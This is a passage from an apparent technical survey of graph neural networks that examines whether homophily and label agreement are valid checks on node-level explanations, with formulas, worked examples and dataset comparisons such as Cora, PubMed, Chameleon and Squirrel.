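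In the evenly mixed graph of the derivation above, a neighbour from a third class affects A and B equally, so the margin between them doesn't change. Such a neighbour can change the margin only when the mix is uneven, for instance when class C is common around A and rare around B. A paper on statistical learning theory may have a few neighbours in probability theory, which papers on genetic algorithms seldom have. Those neighbours help to rule out genetic algorithms, although they belong to neither field.

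### Distinctive neighbourhood patterns

The linear network needs the compatibility matrix to have an inverse, so two classes must not have the same mix of neighbours. This idea is central to *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), in which Ma, Shah and colleagues argue that a GCN needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes to have different ones. Many researchers at the time thought that a GCN needed homophily. In the paper's simplest example, every blue node has the feature 0, every orange node has the feature 1, and links only join blue to orange. After averaging, the blue nodes have a 1 and the orange nodes a 0, so the classes are as easy to separate as before.

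Their theorem assumes that a node's features come from a distribution $\mathcal F_c$ that depends only on its class, that the individual features are independent and never larger than some number $B$, and that each neighbour's class is an independent draw from a distribution $\mathcal D_c$, again set by the node's class. After one averaging step, without a non-linear function, every node $i$ of class $y_i$ has the same expected representation,

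$$\mathbb E[h_i] = W\,\mathbb E_{c \sim \mathcal D_{y_i},\, x \sim \mathcal F_c}[x],$$

and the probability of being at least $t$ away from it is at most

$$2l\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\deg(i)\,t^2}{2\rho^2(W)B^2 l}\right),$$

where $l$ is the number of features and $\rho(W)$ the largest singular value of the weight matrix. So nodes of one class cluster around a common centre, more tightly the more neighbours they have. As a guarantee this is weak. With Cora's 1,433 features, and $t$, $B$ and $\rho(W)$ all equal to 1, the bound only falls below 1 for nodes with about 23,000 neighbours. The theorem is better read as a description of the mechanism.

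A sharper result covers two classes, with a probability $p$ of a link inside a class and $q$ of a link between classes. Averaging the neighbours' features makes a linear classifier less likely to misclassify a node than using the node's own features if

$$\deg(i) > \frac{(p+q)^2}{(p-q)^2} = \frac{1}{(2h-1)^2},$$

where the second form uses $h = p/(p+q)$, for classes of equal size. For a homophily of 0.9 or 0.1 the threshold is 1.56 (the paper prints 1.23), so two neighbours are enough. For 0.6 or 0.4 a node needs more than 25, and for 0.5 no number will do.

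The term $2h-1$ also set the contributions in the linear network, where its sign decided whether same-class neighbours counted for or against the class. Here the term is squared, so its sign has no effect. Good accuracy therefore cannot justify the label-agreement check. A network can be just as accurate at a homophily of 0.1 as at 0.9, even though different-class neighbours are responsible for its predictions at 0.1 and same-class neighbours at 0.9.

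To see whether real graphs have distinctive neighbourhoods, Ma and colleagues count how many neighbours of each class a node $i$ has, call this list $d(i)$, and compare the lists of all pairs of nodes from classes $c$ and $c'$:

$$s(c,c') = \frac{1}{|V_c||V_{c'}|}\sum_{i \in V_c,\, j \in V_{c'}} \cos\bigl(d(i), d(j)\bigr).$$

If two nodes each have one neighbour in class A, eight in B and one in C, their similarity $s$ is 1. The similarity between either of them and a node with eight neighbours in A, one in B and one in C is 0.26. A GCN should do well if $s$ is high between nodes of the same class and low between nodes of different classes. Cora fits this pattern clearly, and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles, fits it less clearly. In Actor, also drawn from Wikipedia, similarity is almost the same within and between classes, and the GCN did worse than a neural network that ignores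 the links.

*When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?* (2023) objects that the argument considers only whether nodes of the same class resemble each other and neglects whether the classes can be told apart. That seems too harsh, since Ma and colleagues do require distinguishable distributions, though they emphasize this less in their main claim. The 2023 paper also reports a "mid-homophily pitfall" in many datasets. The degree condition predicts such a pitfall for two classes, because the required number of neighbours rises without limit as $h$ approaches 0.5.

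### Label informativeness

Platonov and colleagues turned the idea into a single number for a whole graph. Pick a random link and look at the class at one end. How much does it tell you about the class at the other end? Label informativeness is the mutual information of the two classes, divided by the uncertainty (entropy) about one of them:

$$\mathrm{LI} = \frac{I(y_\xi, y_\eta)}{H(y_\xi)} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\,\log\dfrac{p_{ab}}{\bar p_a\,\bar p_b}}{-\sum_a \bar p_a\log \bar p_a},$$

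where $\xi$ and $\eta$ are the two ends of the link, $p_{ab}$ is the probability that they have classes $a$ and $b$, and $\bar p_a$ is the share of link ends in class $a$, as in adjusted homophily. It is 1 if a neighbour's class always settles the node's class and 0 if the two are independent. On large graphs with random links it tends to 0, as long as no class has too small a share of the link ends.

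With two equally common classes, informativeness is 0.53 whether homophily is 0.9 or 0.1. With more classes, it distinguishes kinds of heterophily that homophily does not. For example, adjusted homophily is −0.33 in any graph with four classes of equal size and no same-class links. Informativeness in such a graph is 1 if classes 1 and 4 link only to each other and classes 2 and 3 link only to each other, but 0.21 if every node links evenly to the three other classes.

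Platonov and colleagues found that informativeness tracked accuracy much better than homophily did on artificial graphs. For GraphSAGE, a common network, the rank correlation was 0.93, against 0.05 for adjusted homophily. *ASEHybrid* (2026) still relies on this advantage and rewires graphs to raise their informativeness. But Platonov and colleagues don't claim that the measure predicts accuracy in every case. It treats each link separately, so it misses patterns in a neighbourhood as a whole, and it ignores features. Minesweeper has an informativeness of 0.00, even though the numbers on neighbouring cells make the task far easier.

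Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *When Design Rules Break*, trained networks that differed only in whether they summed or averaged the neighbours' features, and asked what predicts which works better. Over 16 datasets, the informativeness of neighbours' classes had a rank correlation of 0.885 with the advantage of summing. Over 24 datasets, the correlation fell to 0.51 because of four Facebook friendship networks, where neighbours' classes are almost uninformative but summing still does better by 7–10%. They ruled out the average number of neighbours as the cause and have no full explanation. Summing therefore preserves something in those graphs that the class of an individual neighbour does not capture.

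Homophily and informativeness are most useful for judging label agreement when considered together. If both are high, same-class neighbours should rank high. If homophily is low and informativeness is high, a good explanation should mostly contain neighbours from other classes, so label agreement would score it low. If informativeness is near zero, neighbours' classes give no reason to expect agreement above or below chance. The combination of low homophily and high informativeness is rare in the usual benchmarks. In Sharma and Sharma's list, no dataset with an edge homophily below 0.5 has an informativeness above 0.15, compared with 0.59 for Cora and 0.72 for Physics. On most heterophilous benchmarks, label agreement is therefore more likely to be irrelevant than systematically reversed.

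### Benign, malignant and ambiguous heterophily

Removing the links tests more directly whether they help. Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this for 27 datasets in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*. After tuning all four models, they compared a two-layer GCN with the same network without its averaging steps, and a one-layer linear graph network with its feature-only counterpart. They call heterophily benign if both graph networks beat their counterparts, malignant if both lose, and ambiguous if the two comparisons disagree. Of the 21 datasets they count as heterophilous, six were benign, ten malignant and five ambiguous.

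| Dataset | Heterophily | GCN | Without links | Linear graph network | Without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-cooc | benign | 95.4% | 89.4% | 72.4% | 48.9% |
| Amazon-Ratings | benign | 50.1% | 49.6% | 40.7% | 38.6% |
| Roman-Empire | malignant | 48.9% | 66.0% | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Flickr | malignant | 71.4% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 89.9% |
| Penn94 | ambiguous | 82.1% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 73.7% |

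These categories depend on both the graph and the type of network. On Roman-Empire, using links lowered the GCN's accuracy by 17 percentage points. But FSGNN, a network that selects which aggregated features to use, reached 79.9% on the same graph, 14 points more than the feature-only network. So the neighbours in Roman-Empire contain useful information, which a GCN spoils by mixing it with the node's own features. Platonov and colleagues (2023) also found that keeping a node's own representation separate from its neighbours' consistently helped on heterophilous graphs.

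Malignant heterophily also shows how the two purposes of an explanation can conflict. A GCN on Flickr uses a node's neighbours even though they make its predictions worse, so a faithful explanation has to include the harmful ones. Someone who wants to understand why a node belongs to its true class would learn little from those neighbours and would do better to explain a different model.

### Duplicate articles in Chameleon and Squirrel

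The evidence for benign heterophily in real graphs long rested on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of Wikipedia articles in which each article's class is one of five levels of monthly traffic. Ma and colleagues reported 68.0% accuracy for a GCN on Chameleon, against 48.1% for a feature-only network, and 54.5% against 31.7% on Squirrel.

Platonov and colleagues found that more than half of the nodes in each dataset were duplicates (1,387 of 2,277 in Chameleon and 2,978 of 5,201 in Squirrel). One group in Squirrel contains 48 nodes with the same traffic figure, 370,193, and the same 15 neighbours. Because duplicates were in both the training and the test data, a network could classify a test node by recognising its set of neighbours. GraphSAGE classified 75% of the duplicates in Chameleon correctly but only 46% of the other nodes.

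Removing the duplicates eliminates much of the benefit of the links. In Platonov and colleagues' tests, the GCN reached 40.9% on the cleaned Chameleon and 39.5% on the cleaned Squirrel, while a feature-only network reached 36.7% and 36.6%. FSGNN fell from 77.9% to 40.6% on Chameleon and from 68.9% to 35.9% on Squirrel. Luan and colleagues still class the cleaned Chameleon as benign, but the cleaned Squirrel becomes ambiguous.

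The leak also matters for explanations. If a network recognises a node by its exact set of 15 neighbours, those neighbours matter because together they identify the node, and their classes are irrelevant. Label agreement measured on the original graphs would not show whether an explainer had found them.

Researchers still use the original Chameleon and Squirrel graphs. Sharma and Sharma's versions have the original 2,277 and 5,201 nodes, while Jami and colleagues use the cleaned versions. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) bases its main results on the original graphs and reports the cleaned ones in an appendix, where a GCN scores 35.6% on Chameleon and 34.8% on Squirrel. Researchers who make claims about explanations on these two graphs should state which version they used.

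This doesn't undermine the theory of Ma and colleagues, which never depended on the two datasets. They also added links between chosen pairs of classes to Cora until its homophily was 0.25, and a GCN still reached 86% accuracy. But the cleaned data cast doubt on how common such helpful heterophily is in real-world graphs.

### Where disagreement is a useful warning

Label agreement is still a useful check when there is good evidence that a model relies on homophily. In the linear network with a homophily of 0.9, for example, every same-class neighbour raises the score and every other neighbour lowers it, apart from noise in the features. An explainer that ranks an other-class neighbour above a same-class one has then probably made a mistake, which the check can detect.

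The evidence has to concern the model, though, because homophily in the graph is not enough to show that same-class neighbours matter to a prediction. *OmicsGBench* (2026) compared graph networks with a feature-only network on 96 graphs of interacting proteins. Homophily had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the graph networks' advantage, and within single datasets the correlation ranged from −0.46 to 0.31.

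Comparing accuracy with and without the links is a reasonable start. In Luan and colleagues' tests on Cora, the links raise accuracy from 76.4% to 87.8%, so the neighbours clearly matter. On PubMed, a citation network of medical papers, the links raise it only from 86.4% to 88.9%. Predictions there may depend mostly on the papers' words, so important neighbours from other classes would be less alarming.

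It also helps to check how accuracy varies with local homophily. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that on PubMed and a larger citation graph, the GCN beat feature-only networks on nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their class, but lost to them on nodes with a local homophily below 0.4. One would expect this of a network that has learned to treat a node's neighbours as evidence that it shares their class. Jami and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed network's test accuracy shifted with the average local homophily of the nodes that happened to be in the test set. This average explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the network, so local homophily is far from the only factor.

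Given such evidence, low agreement is a reason to look more closely at a prediction. The explainer may have ranked the neighbours badly, the model may have made a mistake, or the prediction may be right for an unusual reason, such as a neighbour that rules out a rival class, and low agreement alone is not enough to determine which. *Zorro* (2021) used true and predicted agreement to examine model mistakes, and found wrongly classified nodes whose selected neighbours nearly all shared their true class but had a different predicted class.

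High agreement is weaker evidence even in a homophilous graph, partly because the chance level is high. The check also treats all same-class neighbours as interchangeable. A neural-network paper full of typical vocabulary may contribute several times as much as one with a short and unusual abstract, but an explainer that ranks those two the wrong way round gets the same score as one that ranks them correctly.

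## Label agreement measured in trained graph networks

Two studies from 2021 measured label agreement in networks trained on real graphs. Kim and Oh treated same-class neighbours as the correct answer and scored attention weights against them. In *Zorro*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues took the explanations as given and used their label agreement to study the models. Both studies are old for this field, and newer work seems to have changed the test more often than repeated it.

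### Why same-class neighbours became the correct answer

Kim and Oh wanted to design better graph attention networks, so they needed to know what attention weights learn. They graded the weights against a correct answer taken from a result about deep networks, which they credit to Guangtao Wang and colleagues.

Because attention weights are positive and add up to one, each layer averages a node's representation with those of its neighbours and makes linked nodes more alike. Suppose two linked nodes start at 0 and 1, and each has a weight of 80% on itself and 20% on the other. The difference between them shrinks to 0.6 after one layer, 0.36 after two and 0.006 after ten. In a deep enough network, all nodes connected by a chain of links end up with the same representation, so no classifier can tell their classes apart. The classes stay separate only if links between them get no weight. Kim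 and Oh conclude that "ideal attention should give all weights to label-agreed neighbors".

This is a weak basis for judging shallow networks. In the example, 36% of the difference remains after two layers, and Kim and Oh tested networks with two and four layers. The example also leaves out the trained weights between layers, which can enlarge the differences again. The argument also requires positive attention weights, but DMP, a design described in the survey *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), uses negative weights as well.

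More importantly, the argument is about how a network should distribute its attention, so it is not evidence of what a particular network did. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about answers that people supply in advance applies here, although Kim and Oh were trying to improve the model, not to judge explanations of it.

Heterophilous graphs cause a further problem. If none of a node's neighbours share its class, the ideal attention ignores all of them, even when their classes would settle the prediction. *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs* (2026) analyses the same kind of two-class graph as Ma and colleagues, with link probabilities $p$ within a class and $q$ between classes. If same-class neighbours get weight $w_+$ and the others $w_-$, averaging multiplies the difference between the two classes by

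$$\frac{w_+p - w_-q}{w_+p + w_-q}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.4$, equal weights give −0.6. The classes have swapped sides, which a trained classifier can easily correct, and they are still well apart. Perfect label agreement, Kim and Oh's ideal, would give 1, so it is the best case here too. But moving attention from equal weights towards that ideal can make the model worse. Attention that favours same-class neighbours four to one gives 0, which leaves nothing to separate the classes, and it takes a preference of sixteen to one to reach 0.6.

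### A divergence that can be infinite

Kim and Oh turned their ideal into a distribution. For a central node $v$, every node in $N(v) \cup \{v\}$ that has its class gets the same share, and the others get nothing:

$$\ell_{vu} = \frac{[y_u = y_v]}{\sum_{s \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} [y_s = y_v]}.$$

If three of a paper's four neighbours share its field, those three and the paper itself get 1/4 each, and the fourth neighbour gets 0. Kim and Oh then compare the attention weights $\alpha_{vu}$ with this distribution using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

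$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_v, \ell_v) = \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu} \log\frac{\alpha_{vu}}{\ell_{vu}}.$$

A low divergence is meant to show that attention follows label agreement, but as printed, the divergence is infinite for every node with at least one neighbour from another class. The formula divides by $\ell_{vu}$, which is 0 for such a neighbour, and the softmax that produces the attention weights always gives that neighbour a weight above zero.

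The published box plots show finite values, and Kim and Oh (2021) remark that the maximum differs between nodes, so they must have handled the zeros somehow. They don't explain how in the paper, its appendix or the instructions for their released code. They may have replaced each zero with a small number $\varepsilon$, which is common practice.

The size of $\varepsilon$ can decide which attention looks better. The following table compares two ways of distributing attention over the paper above:

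| Attention on the four same-class nodes | Attention on the other-class neighbour | Total on the same class | KL with $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ | KL with $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 4.10 |
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.38 |

With the larger $\varepsilon$, the uniform attention in the first row scores better, although it gives twenty times as much weight to the wrong neighbour. With the smaller $\varepsilon$, it scores worse. Leaving out the infinite terms would be worse still, because the uniform attention would then score −0.18, better than a perfect match, and a node could reach the lowest possible value, −0.37, by giving 63% of its attention to the wrong class.

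The second row also shows that the measure penalises both attention to other classes and uneven attention within the node's own class. When all neighbours share the central node's class, only the unevenness matters. The ideal is then uniform attention, so a network that puts 96% of its attention on one of five same-class nodes and 1% on each of the others has a divergence of 1.39. The weighted agreement defined earlier avoids both problems because it only adds up the attention on same-class neighbours.

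### What the attention weights looked like

Kim and Oh compared two ways of scoring a neighbour $u$ before the softmax:

$$e^{\text{original}}_{vu} = a \cdot [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u], \qquad e^{\text{dot}}_{vu} = (W h_v) \cdot (W h_u).$$

The original graph attention network scores a neighbour by concatenating its representation with the central node's and multiplying the result by a trained vector $a$. Dot-product attention scores a neighbour highly if its representation points the same way as the central node's. For Cora, Kim and Oh drew box plots of the divergence over all nodes for each layer of a two-layer and a four-layer network, and included the divergence of uniform attention for comparison.

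Original attention looked much like uniform attention on all three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Dot-product attention diverged more in the last layer, with a longer tail of high values. The gap was larger in networks with more than two layers. Kim and Oh conclude that original attention learns label agreement better than dot-product attention.

That overstates what original attention has learned. Uniform attention ignores the classes, so the share of it that falls on same-class neighbours is exactly the chance level. A method that matches this level shows no sign of having learned label agreement. It has only stayed closer to uniform attention, which already scores well in a homophilous graph.

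The formula for original attention gives one reason it could hardly do better. The score splits into a part that depends on the central node and a part that depends on the neighbour. The central node's part is the same for all its neighbours, and the step before the softmax preserves the neighbours' order. A single set of attention weights (a "head") therefore ranks any two neighbours in the same order for every central node they share. Suppose a class-A paper and a class-B paper both cite the same two papers, one from each class. If the head ranks the class-A neighbour first, its ranking matches label agreement for the class-A citing paper but not for the class-B one. Kim and Oh's networks have eight heads, and the average of these can rank neighbours more flexibly. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) describes this fixed ranking, known as static attention,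 as a failure that a later version of the network, GATv2, fixes by changing the order of two steps.

Kim and Oh offer an explanation for the divergence of dot-product attention. Linked nodes become more alike with each layer, which makes their dot products larger and more variable, and the softmax exaggerates large differences. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, while scores of 5, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. Dot-product attention in a deep network may therefore fall almost entirely on a few neighbours. The supporting proof assumes random weights that are independent of the features, so strictly speaking it describes an untrained network.

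The comparison also included PPI, a set of protein networks in which each protein can have many of 121 labels. The formula for $\ell$ assumes one label per node, and the paper does not define "the same label" for this case. It calculates PPI's homophily by counting the labels that two neighbours share and dividing by 121. Two proteins with the same 12 labels would then have an agreement of only 0.10, so a low value on this scale doesn't mean that neighbours differ.

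### Bad attention or a bad yardstick?

The bigger problem is probably the divergence measure. Dot-product attention concentrates on a few neighbours, which raises the divergence even when all of those neighbours share the central node's class. The box plots therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from attention to neighbours of other classes.

Accuracy doesn't consistently favour original attention either. Kim and Oh also trained a scaled version of dot-product attention, with the extra task of predicting which nodes are linked. It reached 82.7% on Cora, against 83.0% for original attention, but on PubMed it led by 81.3% to 79.0%. On an artificial graph with ten classes, 50 neighbours per node and a homophily of 0.1, it reached 44.3%, compared with 38.7% for original attention and 25.9% for a GCN. With ten equal classes, random links would produce a homophily of 0.1, so the neighbours'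 classes are useless and it helps to concentrate on a few nodes, especially if the central node is one of them. The extra task and the scaling make the comparison imperfect, but it shows no simple link between low divergence and high accuracy.

Even if the attention really was bad and much of it went to neighbours from the wrong class, a faithful explanation would still have to include those neighbours, as with the harmful neighbours on Flickr. The fault would lie with the model. A poor score on label agreement can be a reason to redesign the attention without being a reason to doubt that the weights describe it accurately.

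The attention weights may not describe the whole prediction, because information from a neighbour can pass through several layers and heads. *Source code for GAtt*, the code for a paper on interpreting attention weights, provides a different way to turn them into scores for links.

da Costa and Modenesi tested attention without using labels as the correct answer. Their network can learn to give some neighbours a weight of exactly zero, depending on a trained number $q$. When $q$ is above 1, a neighbour gets no attention if its score is at least $1/(q-1)$ below the highest one. For $q=1.5$, for example, the cut-off is 2 points below the top. Where $q$ moved away from ordinary softmax attention, the network removed 42% of the attention weights. Restoring them in the trained network cost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy, and removing the same proportion at random cost 13.0 points more.

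The drop after restoring the weights is better evidence that the network chose its neighbours well than a comparison with labels, because it measures how the choice affects the predictions. The drop may partly reflect that the network had never trained with those weights. The researchers had expected heterophilous graphs to favour a wide spread of attention, but found that the networks trained on them learned to prune instead.

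### True and predicted agreement on PubMed

Funke and colleagues do not penalise explanations for including neighbours from other classes. Their explainer, also called Zorro, selects a small set of nodes and a small set of features. It keeps the selected values, replaces all others with random values from the dataset, and checks how often the model still predicts the same class. It adds nodes and features one at a time until the prediction stays the same in at least 85% of trials. They judge these explanations by measures such as validity and stability, which do not involve class labels. They use label agreement only afterwards, to learn about the models.

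*Zorro* plots each central node's true agreement against its predicted agreement, both computed over the selected nodes. The plots cover four types of network on PubMed, which has three classes: GCN, GAT (the original graph attention network), GIN and APPNP. GIN sums the representations of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. APPNP first predicts from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions along the links. Orange contours show where correctly classified nodes are concentrated, and blue contours show where wrongly classified nodes are concentrated.

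The smooth contours suggest more detail than the data contain. The reported average explanation sizes correspond to two or three selected nodes for GCN, GAT and APPNP, and about six for GIN. With two selected nodes, agreement can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The study explained 300 nodes per network. If these were typical of the test set, the blue contours are based on about 65 to 70 misclassified nodes for each of GCN, GAT and APPNP (76.5% to 78.2% accuracy) and about 120 for GIN (59.0%).

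The plots also don't show the agreement expected by chance. For direct neighbours, this would be about 0.79, the average local homophily that Kim and Oh give for PubMed. High agreement in most explanations is therefore not evidence that a model prefers same-class neighbours.

Reading the plots is easier with two simple rules, which follow from the definitions. Let $T$ be true agreement and $P$ predicted agreement.

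- If the central node is correctly classified, a selected neighbour can count towards one of the two numbers and not the other only if the model misclassifies that neighbour. At least a share $|T-P|$ of the selected neighbours must then be misclassified.
- If the central node is wrongly classified, any neighbour that counts towards both is also misclassified. The share of misclassified neighbours is at least $T+P-1$.

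In the wrong predictions mentioned earlier, true agreement is close to 1 and predicted agreement is close to 0. For example, the model might put a class-A paper in class B, while the explanation contains three class-A papers that the model classifies correctly. Funke and colleagues find this surprising, since researchers generally expect graph networks to rely on homophily. They suggest that the features may indicate a different class from the links. This is plausible, because the paper's own words may resemble those of class-B papers, but it doesn't explain why three class-A papers should help to preserve a prediction of class B. They may share a few words with class-B papers. Zorro selects features as well as nodes, so a reader could check for those words, but label agreement doesn't include them.

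**Whole groups can be misclassified together.** For GIN and APPNP, some wrongly classified nodes have both numbers close to 1. By the second rule, nearly all their selected neighbours must be misclassified too. These neighbours share the central node's true class, and the model has assigned the whole group to another one. This is unsurprising for APPNP, which spreads its predictions along the links and can therefore spread mistakes. Funke and colleagues conclude that the model used the right nodes but gave them the wrong class. Calling them the right nodes assumes that same-class neighbours are the ones that should matter. The plot does show that both versions of the check can give an almost perfect score when the prediction is wrong, so high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

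Some correctly predicted nodes have low true agreement but high predicted agreement. Most of their selected neighbours belong to other classes, but the model gives them the central node's class and so misclassifies them. For example, if a class-A paper has three class-B papers in its explanation and the model puts all four in class A, true agreement is 0 and predicted agreement is 1. Funke and colleagues found fewer such nodes for APPNP than for GCN and infer that APPNP makes fewer mistakes on the neighbours of nodes with low homophily.

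In this last pattern, influence may run in either direction. The three papers may contain typical class-A vocabulary, which would make them good evidence for class A whatever their official label. Or message passing may have carried the central paper's words to its neighbours and pulled their predictions towards class A. The neighbours' predicted class would then be partly an effect of the central node, and we could learn little from their agreement about why the model classified the central node correctly.

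In all of these cases, the two rules apply to any set of neighbours, including a random one. The plots therefore show more about the model's predictions around a node than about whether the selected neighbours were the ones that mattered.

### Three causes of the same pattern

Take the class-A paper that the model puts in class B, with three correctly classified class-A papers in its explanation. At least three accounts fit:

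- The explainer is poor. The model relied on a class-B neighbour, and the explainer missed it.
- The model is poor. It has learned that a certain word in a neighbour counts towards class B, and the three papers happen to contain it. The explanation is right.
- The neighbourhood is unusual. The model has a sensible rule that works for most papers, but this one combines class-B vocabulary with class-A neighbours.

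True agreement is 1 and predicted agreement is 0 in each account, and more nodes of the same kind would not help distinguish the accounts.

A prediction may have more than one correct explanation. In a separate analysis, Funke and colleagues let their explainer keep searching after it found its first explanation, without reusing any combination of node and feature. For about half of the 300 nodes, it found between two and ten separate explanations, each enough to preserve the prediction in at least 85% of trials. If one explanation consists of same-class neighbours and another of neighbours from a different class, label agreement depends on which one the explainer returns first, even though neither is wrong.

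The normal share of same-class neighbours also depends on the node's class. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) reports a graph with an overall homophily of 78%, ranging from 51% to 92% across classes. In one class, 51% of the links lead to the same class and 40% to one other class. For a node of that class, an explanation with two out of five neighbours from the other class is ordinary, though it would look suspicious compared with the graph's average.

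A model can also do worse on a node because its neighbourhood is rare or because it is heterophilous, and in a homophilous graph the heterophilous neighbourhoods are the rare ones. Ness and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing graphs where homophilous nodes are rare. On PubMed and a larger homophilous citation graph, all seven of their models did worse on the nodes with the lowest local homophily. On the heterophilous Amazon-Ratings, all seven did better on the rare homophilous nodes than on the test set as a whole. They also changed links at random while keeping each node's number of neighbours, and ran trained GCN and GraphSAGE models on the altered graphs. Making nodes more homophilous improved the results in every case, even where homophilous nodes were rare. Low homophily therefore seems to matter more than rarity.

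Ness and colleagues then tested which part of the model caused the errors. The network may mix in so much from other-class neighbours that the evidence for the right class is lost, or the evidence may remain and the last steps of the network may use it wrongly. They froze the message-passing layers and retrained only the steps after them, with a training method that balances the groups of nodes with different local homophily. They then calculated the recovered share, which is the resulting gain on the rare group divided by the gain from retraining the whole network. If full retraining raises a score from 0.50 to 0.60, for instance, and partial retraining raises it to 0.58, the recovered share is 80%.

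Of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with statistically significant results, retraining only the final layer recovered more than 70% of the gain in eight, and retraining all the steps after message passing did so in 13. Neither kind of retraining changed the links or the message-passing layers. So when a wrong prediction comes with an explanation full of other-class neighbours, the network may have kept the evidence for the right class but failed to use it.

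## Label agreement where the explanation is exact by design

When the top-ranked neighbours belong to a different class from the node being explained, the cause may be the explainer, the model or an unusual neighbourhood. One way to rule out the explainer is to use a network whose prediction is a sum with one term per node. Each term is that node's exact contribution, so the network needs no explainer and low label agreement cannot be the result of a bad explanation.

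### The additive network

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, built such a model, the Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN). It learns a feature function $f_{kc}$ for every feature $k$ and class $c$, which turns the feature's value into a number for or against the class. It also learns a distance function $\rho_c$, which weights nodes by their distance from the central node. Each function is a small neural network with a single input, so one plot can show its whole behaviour. In PubMed, where papers are classed by type of diabetes, the plot for "insulin" shows that the word's absence is weak evidence about a paper's class, while frequent use has a clear effect.

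The score of central node $i$ for class $c$ is

$$z_c(i) = \sum_{j \in V} \frac{1}{n_i(\ell_{ij})}\;\rho_c\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\ell_{ij}}\right)\sum_{k} f_{kc}(x_{jk}),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest path between the two nodes and $n_i(\ell)$ is the number of nodes at distance $\ell$ from $i$. Dividing by $n_i$ means that all nodes at the same distance share one fixed weight. The sum covers the whole graph, including the central node itself at distance 0.

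Suppose paper P has two neighbours, Q and R, and R links to two further papers, S and T. Let the distance function be 1 at distance 0, 0.6 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2.

| Node | Distance from P | Weight | Sum of its feature functions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| R | 1 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| S | 2 | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
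| T | 2 | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to P's score of 1.0. Q adds 0.6 whichever other contributions are present, so its Shapley value is also 0.6, with no need to sample coalitions. This holds as long as the graph stays the same. Deleting Q would leave R alone at distance 1 and double its weight, so the score would fall by 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, object that GNAN's node scores are blurred, because a node with no evidence of its own can inherit importance from one nearby. Their objection concerns predictions about a whole graph, where each node's score mixes in the features of all the others. When the prediction is for a single central node, one can rank the terms of the sum directly, and each term contains only one node's features. They also point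 out that doubling $\rho$ and halving every $f$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the height of either curve means little on its own. The contributions are products of the two, so they stay the same.

GNAN's transparency limits its flexibility. It cannot learn that two words matter only when they occur together, or make a neighbour's contribution depend on the central node's own features. The loss of accuracy can still be small. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report 81.1% on Cora, against 81.3% for GraphConv, a standard message-passing network. On Cornell, a heterophilous graph of web pages, GNAN reached 85.7% and GraphConv 65.9%.

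The network applies the same feature functions to every node, including the central one. If $\rho_c$ is positive at distances 0 and 1, a word that counts towards class $c$ in the central paper also counts towards it in a neighbour. The direct neighbours that contribute most to class $c$ are then those with typical class-$c$ vocabulary, and many of them will belong to that class, so some label agreement is built into the network. The pattern reverses if $\rho_c$ is positive at distance 0 and negative at distance 1, because neighbours with words that count against the class then raise its score.

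### Agreement between nodes with several labels

Authors can work in several research areas, and proteins can have several functions. Two such nodes may share some of their labels, so "the same class" needs a new definition. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-label Node Classification On Graph-Structured Data*, use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has. Homophily is its average over all links $E$:

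$$h = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \frac{|Y_i \cap Y_j|}{|Y_i \cup Y_j|},$$

where $Y_i$ is the set of node $i$'s labels. Unlike Kim and Oh's measure for PPI, this gives two nodes with identical labels a similarity of 1. It is undefined for two nodes without any labels, which is a practical problem in OGB-Proteins, a large protein graph where 40% of the nodes have none.

The other option is to look at one label at a time. Per-label agreement for label $c$ is the share of the top $k$ contributors to the score for $c$ that carry $c$ themselves:

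$$A_{k,c}(v) = \frac{|\{u \in T_{k,c}(v) : c \in Y_u\}|}{k}.$$

If an author is labelled databases and data mining, and a co-author is labelled databases, artificial intelligence and information retrieval, they share one of their four distinct labels, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25. Per-label agreement for this co-author is 1 if the prediction being explained is "databases" and 0 if it is "data mining".

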